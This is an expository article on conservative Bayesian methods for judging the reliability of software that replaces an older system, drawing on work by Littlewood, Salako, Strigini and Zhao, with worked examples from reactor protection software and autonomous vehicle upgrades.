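# Judging the reliability of software that replaces an older system: the work of Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao

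## The problem of judging a replacement, and the method used

Software reliability assessment is the branch of engineering that estimates how often a program will fail in use. It matters most for safety-critical software, where a failure can injure or kill people, and one of its harder cases is judging a new program that replaces an old one. Suppose a nuclear reactor's shutdown software, which reads the plant's sensors and stops the reactor when, say, the temperature reaches a threshold, has run for years without a failure. The operator now replaces it with a new version, built to the same requirements by people who have good reason to think it is better. The new version has no operating record, so the problem is to decide how much the old version's excellent record should count as evidence about a different program.

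*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for judging the reliability of a replacement system. The method computes the worst conclusion compatible with the few beliefs about the two systems that an assessor can defend. Bev Littlewood, Kizito Salako and Lorenzo Strigini worked at the Centre for Software Reliability at City, University of London; Xingyu Zhao worked there and at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh. In what follows, the old system is A and its replacement is B.

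### Failure on demand, and the limits of testing

A shutdown system is idle nearly all the time, so failures per hour would be a poor measure of its reliability. Engineers instead use the probability of failure on demand (pfd), which is the chance that the system fails on one randomly chosen occasion when it has to act. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a demand on a reactor's shutdown system as a set of circumstances, represented by sensor readings, in which the reactor must shut down and then stay in a safe state.

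Software failure can be given a probability even though a program that fails in certain circumstances will fail again whenever exactly those circumstances recur. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) explains that nobody knows beforehand which circumstances those are or when they will arise. The pfd measures that uncertainty. Its true value is also unknown, so an assessor can only be more or less confident that it lies below some figure.

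The obvious way to gain confidence is to test. If the pfd is p and the tests are independent of one another, the chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. An engineer who wants 99% confidence that the pfd is no higher than p runs enough tests that a system exactly that bad would get through only one time in a hundred:

(1 − p)^n = 0.01

For p = 0.001 this gives 4,603 tests without a failure. For p = 0.0001, a target ten times stricter, it gives ln 0.01 / ln 0.9999, or about 46,000 tests, which is about ten times as many.

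A few thousand tests can be feasible. Littlewood and Wright report that one utility agreed to put its reactor protection software through 5,000 simulated demands to support a pfd of 0.001. That target was modest because the plant had other defences, including a simple secondary system with no software in it. Other targets would take far too long to test. Littlewood and Wright (1995), in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence for the Quantitative Assessment of System Dependability*, cite the goal for fly-by-wire computers in civil aircraft, which is one failure in a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years. They also repeat a rule of thumb from Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, that a system that has run for some length of time without failing has only an even chance of running that long again without failing.

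Even the feasible tests require assuming that the test cases arise with the same frequencies as real demands, that whoever checks the results catches every failure, and that the outcome of one test does not depend on the outcome of another. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, later showed how an assessor can avoid assuming independence by including doubts about it in the calculation.

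### Prior and posterior

Since testing alone rarely suffices, assessors want to add what they already know: how carefully the developers worked, what other analyses found, how earlier systems behaved. Bayesian statistics gives them a way to do it. The assessor first spreads probability over all the values the pfd might have, and this distribution is the prior. After n tests without failure, each candidate value x keeps its prior weight multiplied by (1 − x)^n, the chance that a system with that pfd would have passed them all. Rescaled so that they add up to one, the new weights form the posterior. High values of the pfd lose weight quickly and low ones hardly at all. The average of the posterior is the assessor's probability that the system will fail on the next demand:

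E[pfd | n passes] = ∫ x(1 − x)^n dF(x) / ∫ (1 − x)^n dF(x)

where F is the prior.

Littlewood and Wright applied this method in 1997 to a small case of replacement, in which a program fails during its test and returns after the developers fix the fault. Repeating the same test as if the program were new would ignore its earlier successes, which seems strict, but it would also ignore the failure, and any program, however poor, will eventually pass a fixed test if it gets enough attempts. Littlewood and Wright therefore used the whole record. With a uniform prior, which treats every pfd between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the first test needs 4,602 demands without a failure to reach 99% confidence that the pfd is no higher than 0.001. If the program fails on demand 1,000, the repaired version needs a further 5,635 failure-free demands. If it fails on the last demand, the repaired version needs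 a further 2,033. The calculation does not assume that the repair lowered the pfd, and it also makes no allowance for a repair that introduces a new and worse fault.

The weak point is the prior. Few people can say why their beliefs about a pfd should follow a uniform curve, or any other exact curve, and with very reliable systems the answer can depend heavily on that choice. In an example from Littlewood and colleagues, an assessor might find it much easier to defend an 80% or higher probability that the pfd is below 0.001 than to defend a particular curve concentrated near zero, such as a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and 1,000.

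### Reasoning from the worst prior that fits

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) starts from such partial statements. Bishop and colleagues introduced it after watching an argument over Sizewell B, a British reactor licensed in the early 1990s. The main protection software was required to have a pfd of 0.0001, and the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence justified that figure. A review of the whole plant then showed that 0.001 would be enough. At one stage people seemed to reason that, since they were fairly confident of 0.0001, they could claim 0.001 and treat that weaker claim as certain. Bishop and colleagues wanted to know whether this reasoning is ever mathematically valid.

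Suppose the assessor is willing to state only that they are 90% sure the pfd is no higher than y = 0.0005. Infinitely many priors fit that statement. The CBI result is the highest probability of failure on the next demand under any of these priors.

Before any testing, the worst prior puts each block of probability as far towards failure as the statement allows, so 90% sits exactly at 0.0005 and the other 10% sits at 1, a system that always fails. The expected pfd is then 0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.10045, which is useless for a safety system. By the same calculation, the Sizewell argument fails in its bare form, because an expert would need 99.91% confidence in 0.0001 to treat 0.001 as true on judgement alone.

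Tests change the picture, because a system with a pfd of 1 would have failed the first one. Bishop and colleagues proved that the worst prior still has just two points. The 90% stays at y, while the 10% moves to some value z between y and 1, and the expected pfd becomes

[0.9·y(1 − y)^n + 0.1·z(1 − z)^n] / [0.9(1 − y)^n + 0.1(1 − z)^n]

z is the value that makes this fraction largest. A higher z means a less reliable system, but a system that unreliable would probably have failed a test by now, so the worst case is a compromise between the two. After 100 tests without a failure, z is about 0.011, and the weight on it has fallen from 10% to just under 4%. Bishop and colleagues' results for y = 0.0005 show how fast the bound improves.

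| Tests passed without failure | Worst-case pfd, 90% prior confidence | Worst-case pfd, 99% prior confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10045 | 0.010495 |
| 10 | 0.004235 | 0.000852 |
| 100 | 0.000891 | 0.000537 |
| 1,000 | 0.000539 | 0.000504 |

So a hundred passed tests can support a claim that could not be supported without them. But neither column can fall below 0.0005, however many tests the system passes. The assessor never said that the pfd might be lower than y, so the worst-case prior puts no probability there for passed tests to increase. One remedy is a belief in perfection, meaning some probability that the system has no design faults and a pfd of exactly zero. If half of the assessor's total probability goes to perfection and overall confidence in 0.0005 stays at 90%, the worst-case figure after 1,000 tests drops to 0.000186, and it keeps falling with further tests.

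The worst-case prior depends on the question. With the same 90% belief and 100 clean tests, the assessor might instead ask how confident to be that the pfd is at most 0.001. The worst place for the doubtful 10% then moves from 0.011 to just above 0.001, where the system still misses the target but would very likely have passed every test. This gives a worst-case confidence of about 90.4%. Someone who reused the earlier prior would get about 96% and wrongly think that figure cautious. Bishop and colleagues give the same warning about the chance of surviving a whole lifetime of demands, which needs its own worst-case prior.

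Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, call this conservatism "relative, not absolute" because it depends on the observations, the stated beliefs, the statistical model and the claim. They also distinguish the worst-case prior from the assessor's beliefs. A two-point prior rules out almost every possible value of the pfd, and no reasonable assessor believes that. The assessor's beliefs are the partial statements that every candidate prior must satisfy, and the worst-case prior is the candidate that gives the most pessimistic result. If the assessor adds statements until only one prior satisfies them all, CBI becomes ordinary Bayesian inference.

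Assuming the worst prior that fits the evidence increases the number of tests needed. Salako and Muhammad considered a requirement of about 99% confidence that a program will handle its next 46 demands. Under the uniform prior, the program meets this requirement after 4,602 clean demands. They then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior assigns to three ranges of the pfd, with boundaries at 0.000001 and 0.0001, and let CBI choose the worst prior that fits. The number of clean demands needed rose to 46,861. The tenfold difference comes from the shape of the uniform prior inside those ranges, for which an assessor may have had no evidence.

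### The claim that the new system is no worse

To bring system A into the assessment of system B, Littlewood and colleagues add one more partial belief. They call it NWTES, for "not worse than the existing system", and define it as

P(pfd of B ≤ pfd of A) = φ

Here φ is the assessor's confidence in the improvement. The prior now covers pairs of values, which form a square with A's pfd on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical. The two pfds are equal on the diagonal, and φ is the total probability on or below it. The definition does not specify how much better B is, and it counts exact equality as success. It also does not limit how bad B might be if it is worse than A, which has probability 1 − φ. B can be worse even after a careful upgrade. A bug fix can add a bug, and a new component can meet its own specification better than the old one did when that specification misstates what the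 whole system needs.

Regulators have long used similar ideas informally. Littlewood and colleagues point to the "510(k)" route in the United States, which simplifies approval for a new medical device if its maker shows that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. French railway law requires that a change leave safety "globally at least equivalent" to its previous level. Both rules require a demonstration of equivalence, whereas under NWTES the assessor states the probability that the comparison holds and can then calculate how much that probability supports a claim about the new system's reliability. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had formalised these ideas mathematically.

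The international safety standard IEC 61508 uses the term "proven in use" for past operation that serves as evidence for future operation. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement & Statistical Evidence*, say the standard accepts such evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. They find this too strict, since a small change rarely ruins a system and the old record keeps some relevance. Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, describes a much looser rule in Part 3, the software part of the standard, which required only "sufficiently similar" use.

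Ladkin's invented example shows where that can lead. A supplier has half a million hours of failure-free data on the software in a temperature sensor. The supplier fits new peripheral chips, which on all the evidence behave like the old ones, and sells the sensor to a plant that reaches extreme conditions every day rather than occasionally. In those conditions the new chips raise more error signals, sometimes four at once, which the software has never had to handle for long. A log overflows, and the sensor fails about every two weeks, although the software has not changed and the requirement allowed roughly one failure in ten years. An NWTES claim would not have prevented the mistake, but the supplier would have had to say how sure they were that the new arrangement was no worse, and why.

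Statisticians also had the two-stage Bayesian model, which uses evidence about one system to assess another. Kaplan (1983), in *On a Two-Stage Bayesian Procedure for Determining Failure Rates from Experiential Data*, describes it as applying Bayes' theorem twice, first to build a general distribution and then to specialise it to a particular machine. The model treats A and B as draws from one population, such as the products of a single development team, so the assessor can use data on A to learn about the population and therefore about B. Bunea, Charitos and colleagues (2005), in *Two-stage Bayesian models*, report that such models were by then standard practice for nuclear plant data, and give the German ZEDB and Swedish T-Book databases as examples.

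For software the gain is small. In their 1995 model, Littlewood and Wright called two products "similar" if an assessor, asked beforehand which would prove more reliable, would have no preference. If three earlier products had each met ten million demands without a failure, most of the priors they tried gave a fourth only about a 75% chance of doing the same. They conjectured that, in general, k − 1 perfect predecessors give a chance of (k − 1)/k, which is one half for a single predecessor. The model also leaves out the main thing people believe about a replacement, that it is better. It assumes that the assessor has no preference between A and B, which is the opposite of an NWTES claim.

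Littlewood and colleagues have two objections to two-stage models. The first is that the assessor must supply a complete distribution over the unknown features of the population. This is hard with evidence from one system and harder with two or more, because the assessor must also describe every way their reliabilities might be related. Nuclear data support this objection. Bunea, Charitos and colleagues (2003), in *Two-stage Bayesian models*, showed that with only ten or so plants, the analyst's initial choice of that distribution still affects the results however long each plant runs.

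They also object that experience with old systems must be fully appropriate to the new one. Nominally identical machines in identical surroundings meet that condition, but assessors can seldom show that software products do. Software comes about as close as it can when one purpose-built system replaces another in the same job at the same plant. Even then, Littlewood and colleagues do not assume that A and B come from a common population. They ask the assessor for φ and for whatever the record of A can justify, and assume the worst case for the rest of the prior.

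## What confidence in an improvement allows one to claim

An NWTES claim alone implies almost nothing about B's reliability, because A itself may be very unreliable. The claim an assessor can make for B depends on what they know about A. Littlewood and colleagues considered four cases, ranging from a single known value of A's pfd to a complete distribution for it, and looked for the highest expected pfd that B could have in each. Bishop and colleagues favour this figure because an engineer can use it directly in the calculation for the wider plant, where using a full distribution for every subsystem would be very difficult.

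### A known pfd, or only a bound on it

In the simplest case the assessor somehow knows that A's pfd is exactly pA. With probability φ, B's pfd is no higher than pA. With probability 1 − φ it is higher, and nothing the assessor has said stops it from being 1. The worst case for B's expected pfd is therefore

φ·pA + (1 − φ)·1 = 1 − φ(1 − pA)

With pA = 0.001 and φ = 0.9, this comes to 0.1009. With φ = 1, it comes to 0.001, the same as A's figure. Even someone certain that B is no worse than A therefore can't claim a better figure for B, because B might be exactly as good as A.

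In practice A's record supports only a bound. Let α be the assessor's doubt about that bound, so that A's pfd is at most pA with probability 1 − α. B is now sure to be good only if A meets its bound and B is also no worse than A. Of the probability φ that B is no worse, as much as α could fall on cases where A misses its bound, and being no worse than a bad system is little help. That leaves at least φ − α for the cases where B's pfd is at most pA. In all the others it could be 1, so for φ above α the worst case is

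(φ − α)·pA + 1 − (φ − α) = 1 − (φ − α)(1 − pA)

If an assessor is 99% sure that A's pfd is at most 0.001, and 90% sure that B is no worse, the worst-case probability that B fails on a demand is 1 − 0.89 × 0.999, or about 0.111. Nearly all of this comes from adding the 1% and 10% doubts and assuming an 11% chance that B fails every time.

Strigini (2025), in slides for a June workshop, points out that a weaker backup argument, which would still limit the probability of an accident if the main claim were wrong, reduces the initial risk but stops helping after a while. If the assessor here could rule out any pfd above 0.01 for B, the figure of 0.111 would drop to about 0.002. After roughly 120 passed tests, the backup would make no difference, because the tests alone would have made such high values unlikely enough.

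Once B has passed n tests without failure, the worst-case prior puts probability φ − α at pA and the rest at a single higher value z. This is the two-point prior that Bishop and colleagues found for a single system, with pA as the bound and φ − α as the confidence in it. So for this purpose, A's whole record and all the reasons for thinking B an improvement are together equivalent to 89% confidence that B's pfd is at most 0.001.

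The value of z depends on the bound S that results:

z = (1 + nS) / (n + 1)

Salako and Muhammad call such points attractors. Each block of probability lies as close to z as the stated beliefs allow. The same rule gives the worst-case priors in the more complicated cases below.

With the numbers above, ten failure-free tests lower the worst case from 0.111 to 0.00513, and 1,000 lower it to 0.00104. Under the same worst-case prior, those 1,000 tests also raise the confidence that B is no worse than A from 90% to about 96%. This may be enough for the operator of a plant that needs a pfd of about 0.001.

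But the bound never goes below 0.001, even when φ is 1, just as the bound for a single system could not fall below the assessor's stated figure. Both of the assessor's statements have the form "no higher than", and in the worst case both are equalities, so A is exactly as good as the assessor's bound for it and B is exactly as good as A.

### What a belief in perfection adds

A belief in perfection removes this floor too, but here the belief is about A. Littlewood and colleagues add a probability θ that A is perfect. If A has a pfd of zero and B is no worse, then B must have a pfd of zero too. The two events "A is perfect" and "B is no worse than A" have probabilities θ and φ, and they can avoid each other only to the extent that there is room, so both happen with probability at least

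φ + θ − 1

With φ = 0.9 and θ = 0.5, there is at least a 40% chance that both systems are perfect. This follows from the assessor's two claims, neither of which is directly about B's perfection.

For θ between 1 − φ and 1 − α, the worst-case prior for B has φ + θ − 1 at zero, 1 − θ − α at pA and 1 − φ + α at z. The bound is the average of these three values after the tests have reweighted them:

S = [(1 − φ + α)·z(1 − z)^n + (1 − θ − α)·pA(1 − pA)^n] / [(1 − φ + α)(1 − z)^n + (1 − θ − α)(1 − pA)^n + φ + θ − 1]

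With enough tests z falls below pA. The middle block then moves down to z as well, which leaves only two points, one of them at zero. These are some of the resulting bounds, again with pA = 0.001 and α = 0.01:

| Probability θ that A is perfect | φ | 10 tests | 1,000 tests | 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none stated | 0.9 | 0.00513 | 0.00104 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.0047 | 0.00036 | 0.000037 |
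| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.0042 | 0.000061 | 0.0000061 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.00085 | 0.00027 | 0.000028 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.00039 | 0.000019 | 0.0000019 |

The bound no longer has a floor, and from 1,000 tests onwards, running ten times as many tests makes it about ten times lower. With φ = 0.9 and θ = 0.5, the probability at zero grows from 40% before testing to about 73% after 10,000 tests.

After ten tests, φ affects the bound more than θ does. Raising φ from 0.9 to 1 cuts the bound more than fivefold when θ is 0.5, while raising θ from 0.5 to 0.95 hardly changes it when φ is 0.9. By 10,000 tests, θ has the larger effect, because the tests have almost ruled out that B is bad and the remaining question is whether it is perfect or merely good.

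All of this requires φ + θ to exceed 1. For example, an assessor who is 90% sure of the improvement must give A more than a 10% chance of being perfect. Otherwise, in the worst case, A is perfect only when B is worse, and the floor at pA applies again.

Bishop and colleagues considered replacing the expert's belief in perfection with some small probability that the pfd is below a second, much lower figure. This works mathematically, and the floor moves down to the lower figure. They objected that people are very poor at judging the extreme tails of a distribution. They think an expert would be more comfortable arguing that a program is so simple, and its formal verification so convincing, that its builders may have "got it completely right". This argument suits a small shutdown program much better than a large one that everybody expects to contain faults. Littlewood and colleagues call the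 best way of learning the probability of perfection an open question. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) mentions later work on vehicles that change, which also uses prior confidence in fault-freeness to get more evidence from earlier operation when data from after the change are scarce.

### When the assessor has a whole distribution for A

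If long experience with A justifies a complete distribution for its pfd, with density f, the floor disappears only if φ = 1. This is so even though a continuous distribution can extend down to zero without any belief in perfection.

With φ = 0.9, the worst-case prior puts the 10% of doubt on the cases where A is at its best. B is worse than A exactly when A's pfd is among the lowest 10% of its possible values, and so B's own pfd never falls in that range. The floor is the value q below which A's pfd lies with probability 1 − φ. Between q and z, B's pfd equals A's, and all the remaining probability lies at z. If W stands for that remainder, which is 1 − φ plus the probability that A's pfd exceeds z, the bound is

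S = [W·z(1 − z)^n + ∫ x(1 − x)^n f(x) dx] / [W(1 − z)^n + ∫ (1 − x)^n f(x) dx]

where both integrals run from q to z.

Littlewood and colleagues tried this with a Beta distribution for A with parameters 1 and 1,000, whose average is 0.000999. They also tried a distribution that allows for A being perfect, in which A's pfd is zero with probability θ and otherwise follows the same Beta distribution.

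| Beliefs | Floor | 1,000 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 0.9 | 0.000105 | 0.000673 | 0.000261 | 0.000135 |
| φ = 0.99 | 0.0000101 | 0.000538 | 0.00016 | 0.0000392 |
| φ = 0.9, θ = 0.5 | none | 0.000252 | 0.0000279 | 0.00000376 |
| φ = 0.9, θ = 0.95 | none | 0.0000558 | 0.00000604 | 0.00000061 |

Before any tests, the formula gives 0.101 for φ = 0.9 and 0.011 for φ = 0.99, but the paper prints 0.201 and 0.111.

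The paper also attributes a gain of two to three orders of magnitude to the belief in perfection combined with strong confidence in the improvement. Only one of the six comparisons at φ = 0.9 shows a gain that large. With θ = 0.95 and 100,000 tests, the bound is about 220 times lower than without the belief in perfection. For θ = 0.5, the gain is less than threefold after 1,000 tests, about ninefold after 10,000 and 36-fold after 100,000. The gain keeps growing because the bound without the belief in perfection cannot fall below a certain level, while the bound with it keeps falling. The size of the gain therefore depends mostly on how long the testing lasts.

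### Why the old distribution is not a cautious prior for the new system

An assessor may have a trusted distribution for A's pfd and be certain that B is no worse. Littlewood and colleagues showed that it is optimistic to use A's distribution as the prior for B and update it with B's tests. This shortcut seems to ignore the whole improvement for the sake of caution, and it avoids having to consider pairs of pfds.

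Their example has a Beta distribution for A with parameters 0.9 and 900. If B starts with the same distribution, its expected pfd after n clean tests is 0.9 / (900.9 + n). The worst case compatible with φ = 1 is higher:

| Tests passed without failure | Expected pfd, A's distribution as B's prior | Worst case with φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000999 | 0.000999 |
| 1,000 | 0.000473 | 0.0005 |
| 10,000 | 0.0000826 | 0.000138 |
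| 100,000 | 0.0000089 | 0.0000263 |

With no tests, the shortcut gives the same figure as the worst case, so it is conservative at that point. After 1,000 tests its figure is about 5% too low, and after 100,000 the worst case is nearly three times the shortcut's figure.

A system with a pfd of 0.001 has about one chance in 22,000 of passing 10,000 tests without failing. If B's pfd has the same distribution as A's, passing them all therefore almost eliminates the probability that B's pfd is that high, and the average drops quickly. Being certain that B is no worse than A does not justify that drop, because B might be only slightly unreliable whenever A is very unreliable, and tests are much less likely to reveal slight unreliability.

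For 10,000 tests, the worst-case prior sets B's pfd to z = 0.000238 whenever A's is higher than that, and makes it equal to A's otherwise. About 76% of A's distribution lies above z. If B has the same distribution as A, passing all the tests reduces the probability that B's pfd is above z from 76% to about 6%. The worst-case prior instead puts that 76% at z, where a system passes all 10,000 tests about 9% of the time, and the tests reduce it only to about 42%. The shortcut of giving B the same distribution as A seems safe because it is less favourable to B before the tests, but it leads to a more favourable result after them.

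Littlewood and colleagues note that the same mathematics applies when one program moves to a new environment. An assessor who is sure that the new environment is no more stressful, and so keeps the old distribution for the program's pfd, can become far too optimistic as failure-free tests accumulate. Here too the belief may be wrong, as with the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial platform, which was reused in Ariane 5, where the flight conditions turned out to be less benign for it.

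### Are the bounds too pessimistic to use?

Littlewood and colleagues compare their results with the classical calculation, which finds how many failure-free tests give 99% confidence in a given pfd. With φ = 0.9 and the Beta distribution just described, 100,000 tests reduce the worst-case expected pfd to 0.000114, whereas the classical method requires only 40,394 tests to support that figure. With φ = 1, the same 100,000 tests reduce it to 0.0000263, for which the classical method requires about 175,000. Littlewood and colleagues say the second result holds when confidence in the improvement is 99% or more, but it comes from a table row that assumes complete certainty.

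These comparisons are between an average and a confidence bound, which are different measures. Under a uniform prior, the 4,602 clean tests that give 99% confidence in a pfd of 0.001 also give an expected pfd of about 0.00022. With the same prior, an expected pfd of 0.0000263 takes about 38,000 tests. The apparent reduction from 175,000 tests to 100,000 therefore does not show that certainty about the improvement reduces the testing needed. A uniform prior is not conservative, though, and makes a poor standard. The figures do show that doubt about the improvement has a large effect, since lowering φ from 1 to 0.9 makes the result of the same 100,000 tests more than four times worse.

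Littlewood and colleagues chose all these numbers arbitrarily, as illustrations, and do not claim they are realistic for any actual system. They also accept that the bounds may sometimes be too conservative to use directly in a safety case, and that an assessor may then turn to a more optimistic model. They argue that the method is still useful as a check on that model, because the assessor can work out what beliefs would be needed to get the same answer from the conservative method.

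For example, suppose someone argues informally that B has an expected pfd of 0.0001 after 1,000 clean tests. Suppose also that the assessor holds the earlier beliefs about A (99% confidence in 0.001) and has 90% confidence in the improvement. The worst-case expected pfd is then as low as 0.0001 only if the assessor is also about 87% sure that A has no faults at all. If the assessor is less sure than that, the informal argument relies on some optimism that nobody has defended.

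A worst-case prior can also look absurd, which Salako and colleagues treat as a reason to re-examine the assessor's beliefs. The assessor may have left out something that the evidence supports, or made a mistake in turning the evidence into probabilities. The prior may also be an extreme version of plausible ones, in which case disliking its conclusion is no reason to exclude it. An assessor who finds it absurd that B is still at 0.001 after 10,000 failure-free tests probably thinks that A could be much better than 0.001, and needs to say how likely that is and on what evidence.

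## Carrying test evidence from one vehicle version to the next

In the calculations so far, A's record mattered only through the assessor's prior beliefs about A, and only B's tests counted. This is awkward for self-driving cars, because manufacturers update them often and most of the available mileage belongs to earlier versions. In *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, Strigini imagines an owner who has used a car for a long time without an accident and then uploads an upgrade meant to make it safer. Treating the upgraded car as having no experience seems crazy to Strigini, but working out how much the old mileage proves is hard.

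Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, combine both versions' records in one calculation. Version A has driven nA miles without a fatality, and they ask how many fatality-free miles, nB, version B must drive. They use the probability of a fatality per mile (pfm), which is the pfd with a driven mile in place of a demand. They calculate the assessor's confidence that B's pfm is no higher than a required bound p, whereas Littlewood and colleagues had calculated an expected failure probability.

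### How many miles the new version needs

The bound in their main example is p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, or about one fatality in 92 million miles, which was the rate for human drivers in the United States in 2013. The developers' engineering goal, ε, is 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, one hundredth of that rate. At one point the paper describes a car that meets the bound as 100 times safer than humans, but such a car would only need to match the human rate.

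Before any road testing, the assessor is 90% confident that A meets the engineering goal. From here on, θ stands for this confidence rather than for a belief in perfection. The confidence might come from simulation, or from a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car and contains no machine learning, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods. The assessor also accepts that no car can have a pfm below pl = 10⁻¹⁵, because a tyre or engine can fail catastrophically even if the software is perfect.

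For a single version, the worst-case prior puts 90% of the probability at ε and 10% just above p. Confidence in the bound then reaches 95% after 69 million fatality-free miles. A widely cited RAND Corporation study, which used classical statistics without prior beliefs, required 275 million. The reduction comes entirely from the 90% prior confidence in the goal; with only 10%, the conservative method requires 476 million miles.

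For two versions the assessor adds the NWTES claim, that B's pfm is no higher than A's with probability φ. Zhao and colleagues proved that the worst-case prior then has three points:

| Probability | A's pfm | B's pfm | Weight if θ = 0.9 and φ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ + θ − 1 | ε | ε | 0.89 |
| 1 − θ | p | just above p | 0.10 |
| 1 − φ | pl | just above p | 0.01 |

Where B misses the bound, the worst case makes both versions as good as the beliefs allow, so that clean driving does little to rule the possibility out. Where B meets it, the worst case makes both versions as bad as the beliefs allow. As before, the doubts about A and about the improvement fall on separate cases. If φ + θ is 1 or less, no probability is left for a good B, and the assessor can have no confidence in B however far it drives. Otherwise the worst-case confidence is

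(φ + θ − 1)(1 − ε)^(nA + nB) / [(φ + θ − 1)(1 − ε)^(nA + nB) + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^(nA + nB) + (1 − φ)(1 − pl)^nA (1 − p)^nB]

With φ = 1 the last term vanishes and only the total nA + nB matters, so A's miles count in full as B's. If A has already driven 69 million miles, B needs none. With φ = 0.99, B needs about 19 million miles to make up for the 1% of doubt. With φ = 0.8, Zhao and colleagues read about 170 million off their graph, and their formula gives 177 million. The same formula gives the rest of this table:

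| Fatality-free miles by A | Miles B needs, φ = 1 | φ = 0.99 | φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 million | 79 million | 194 million |
| 69 million | 0 | 19 million | 177 million |
| 360 million | 0 | 0 | 161 million |
| 1 billion | 0 | 0 | 167 million |
| 10 billion | 0 | 0 | 258 million |
| 50 billion | 0 | 362 million | 662 million |

For scale, Waymo had driven a little over 20 million autonomous miles on public roads when Zhao and colleagues wrote.

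The two-version result also requires that neither version has had a fatality. Zhao and colleagues' formula for a single version allows for fatalities, but one death raises the required mileage from 69 million to about 1.56 billion. A death changes the worst case by moving the 90% probability from ε down to pl. A fatality would be extremely unlikely at pl, so the death counts as strong evidence against the assessor's favourable belief.

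### Why 80% confidence costs more than starting afresh

With φ = 0.8, B needs 177 million miles, even though it is probably the safer car and A has already driven the 69 million miles it needed. It looks as if the assessor would do better to discard A's record and test B as a new vehicle.

A's assessment began with 90% confidence in the engineering goal and B's does not, so the comparison isn't like for like. The assessor has said only that B is probably no worse than A, which in the worst case gives B a starting confidence of 0.8 + 0.9 − 1, or 70%. From there, B would need 194 million miles of its own to reach 95%, and A's 69 million miles reduce that by only 17 million. With φ = 0.99, the starting confidence is 89%, and A's record removes 60 million of the 79 million miles that B would otherwise need.

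Zhao and colleagues give much the same explanation. They add that discarding knowledge may be unwise, though comparing the results with and without it can be informative. An assessor who is also 90% confident that B meets the goal, perhaps because both versions share a safety subsystem, should include that confidence in the calculation.

Salako and colleagues did this in 2021, rounding the figures to p = 10⁻⁸ and ε = 10⁻¹⁰. With these values, a single version needs about 75 million miles. Even with the extra belief, if the assessor is less sure of an improvement (φ) than they already were of B's quality (θ), the worst-case confidence does not depend on φ, and it follows from the paper's formula that A's miles never help. With φ = 0.8, θ = 0.9 and 75 million miles by A, B needs about 88 million, which is still more than if the assessor had never heard of A.

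### When more safe miles by A reduce confidence in B

In the table above, with φ = 0.8, the testing B needs falls until A has driven about 360 million miles, then rises without limit. With φ = 0.99, B needs no testing while A's mileage is between about 93 million and 14 billion. Beyond that, B needs testing again, even though the only change is that A has driven further without killing anyone.

The cause is the point at which A's pfm is pl and B's is just above p. A's first few hundred million miles mostly count against the possibility that both versions are just above p, and as that becomes unlikely, confidence in B rises. Almost all the remaining probability is then split between two cases, one in which both versions are at ε and one in which A is nearly perfect and B just misses the bound. Each further safe mile by A multiplies the odds of the first case against the second by (1 − ε)/(1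 − pl). This factor is very slightly less than 1, but over billions of miles the effect becomes large. A's record eventually becomes evidence that A is nearly perfect, and in this prior A is nearly perfect only when B is inadequate.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, point out another odd effect, this time at the start of A's record. Suppose the assessor has 90% confidence that each version meets its goal, and φ = 0.95. The worst-case prior now has a fourth point, with 5% of the probability, at which A fails every time and B meets its goal. That 5% is part of the 90% confidence in B. A's first success rules out this point, so confidence in B drops from 90% to 89.5%. With Salako and colleagues' figures and no tests of B, it takes about 12 million successes by A to get back to 90%. Confidence peaks at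 about 94% after 460 million successes, is below 90% again after about 6.4 billion, and is under 0.1% by 100 billion.

Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to this prior, and they agree that nobody's experience suggests that if A turns out to be superb, B must be just bad enough to miss the requirement. But none of the assessor's stated beliefs rules the prior out, so they say the assessor should check whether something was left out, as with other priors that look absurd. They call it unethical and dangerous to choose whichever form of belief gives the best figures.

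### Two claims that sound alike

The assessor may have left out the reason for expecting B to be better. Suppose that B is a plug-in replacement for A, built to the same specification by a method with a better history. If someone repeatedly picked one system built by each method, the one built by B's method would be at least as safe in, say, 95% of the pairs. This supports P(pfd of B ≤ pfd of A) = 0.95, but it doesn't show which pairs make up the other 5%. They could easily be the pairs in which the old method happened to produce an unusually good system. A long record without failures is evidence that this particular A is unusually good. The assessor can then reasonably become less sure that B is at least as safe as A, but has much less reason to conclude that B misses its own target.

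Now suppose instead that B is A with an independent safety monitor added, which can stop the car when it detects danger. Whatever situations A handles safely, B should handle safely too. The set of demands on which B fails, U_B, is then contained in the set on which A fails, U_A, and so

pfd of B = Σ P(D) over D in U_B ≤ Σ P(D) over D in U_A = pfd of A

The argument doesn't require knowing which demands are in either set, or how reliable A is. Some doubt, 1 − φ, remains because added safety equipment occasionally makes a system less safe and the analysis may contain a mistake. The assessor can estimate 1 − φ from how often that has happened with similar changes. Because this doubt is about the change itself, it doesn't grow if A turns out to be reliable.

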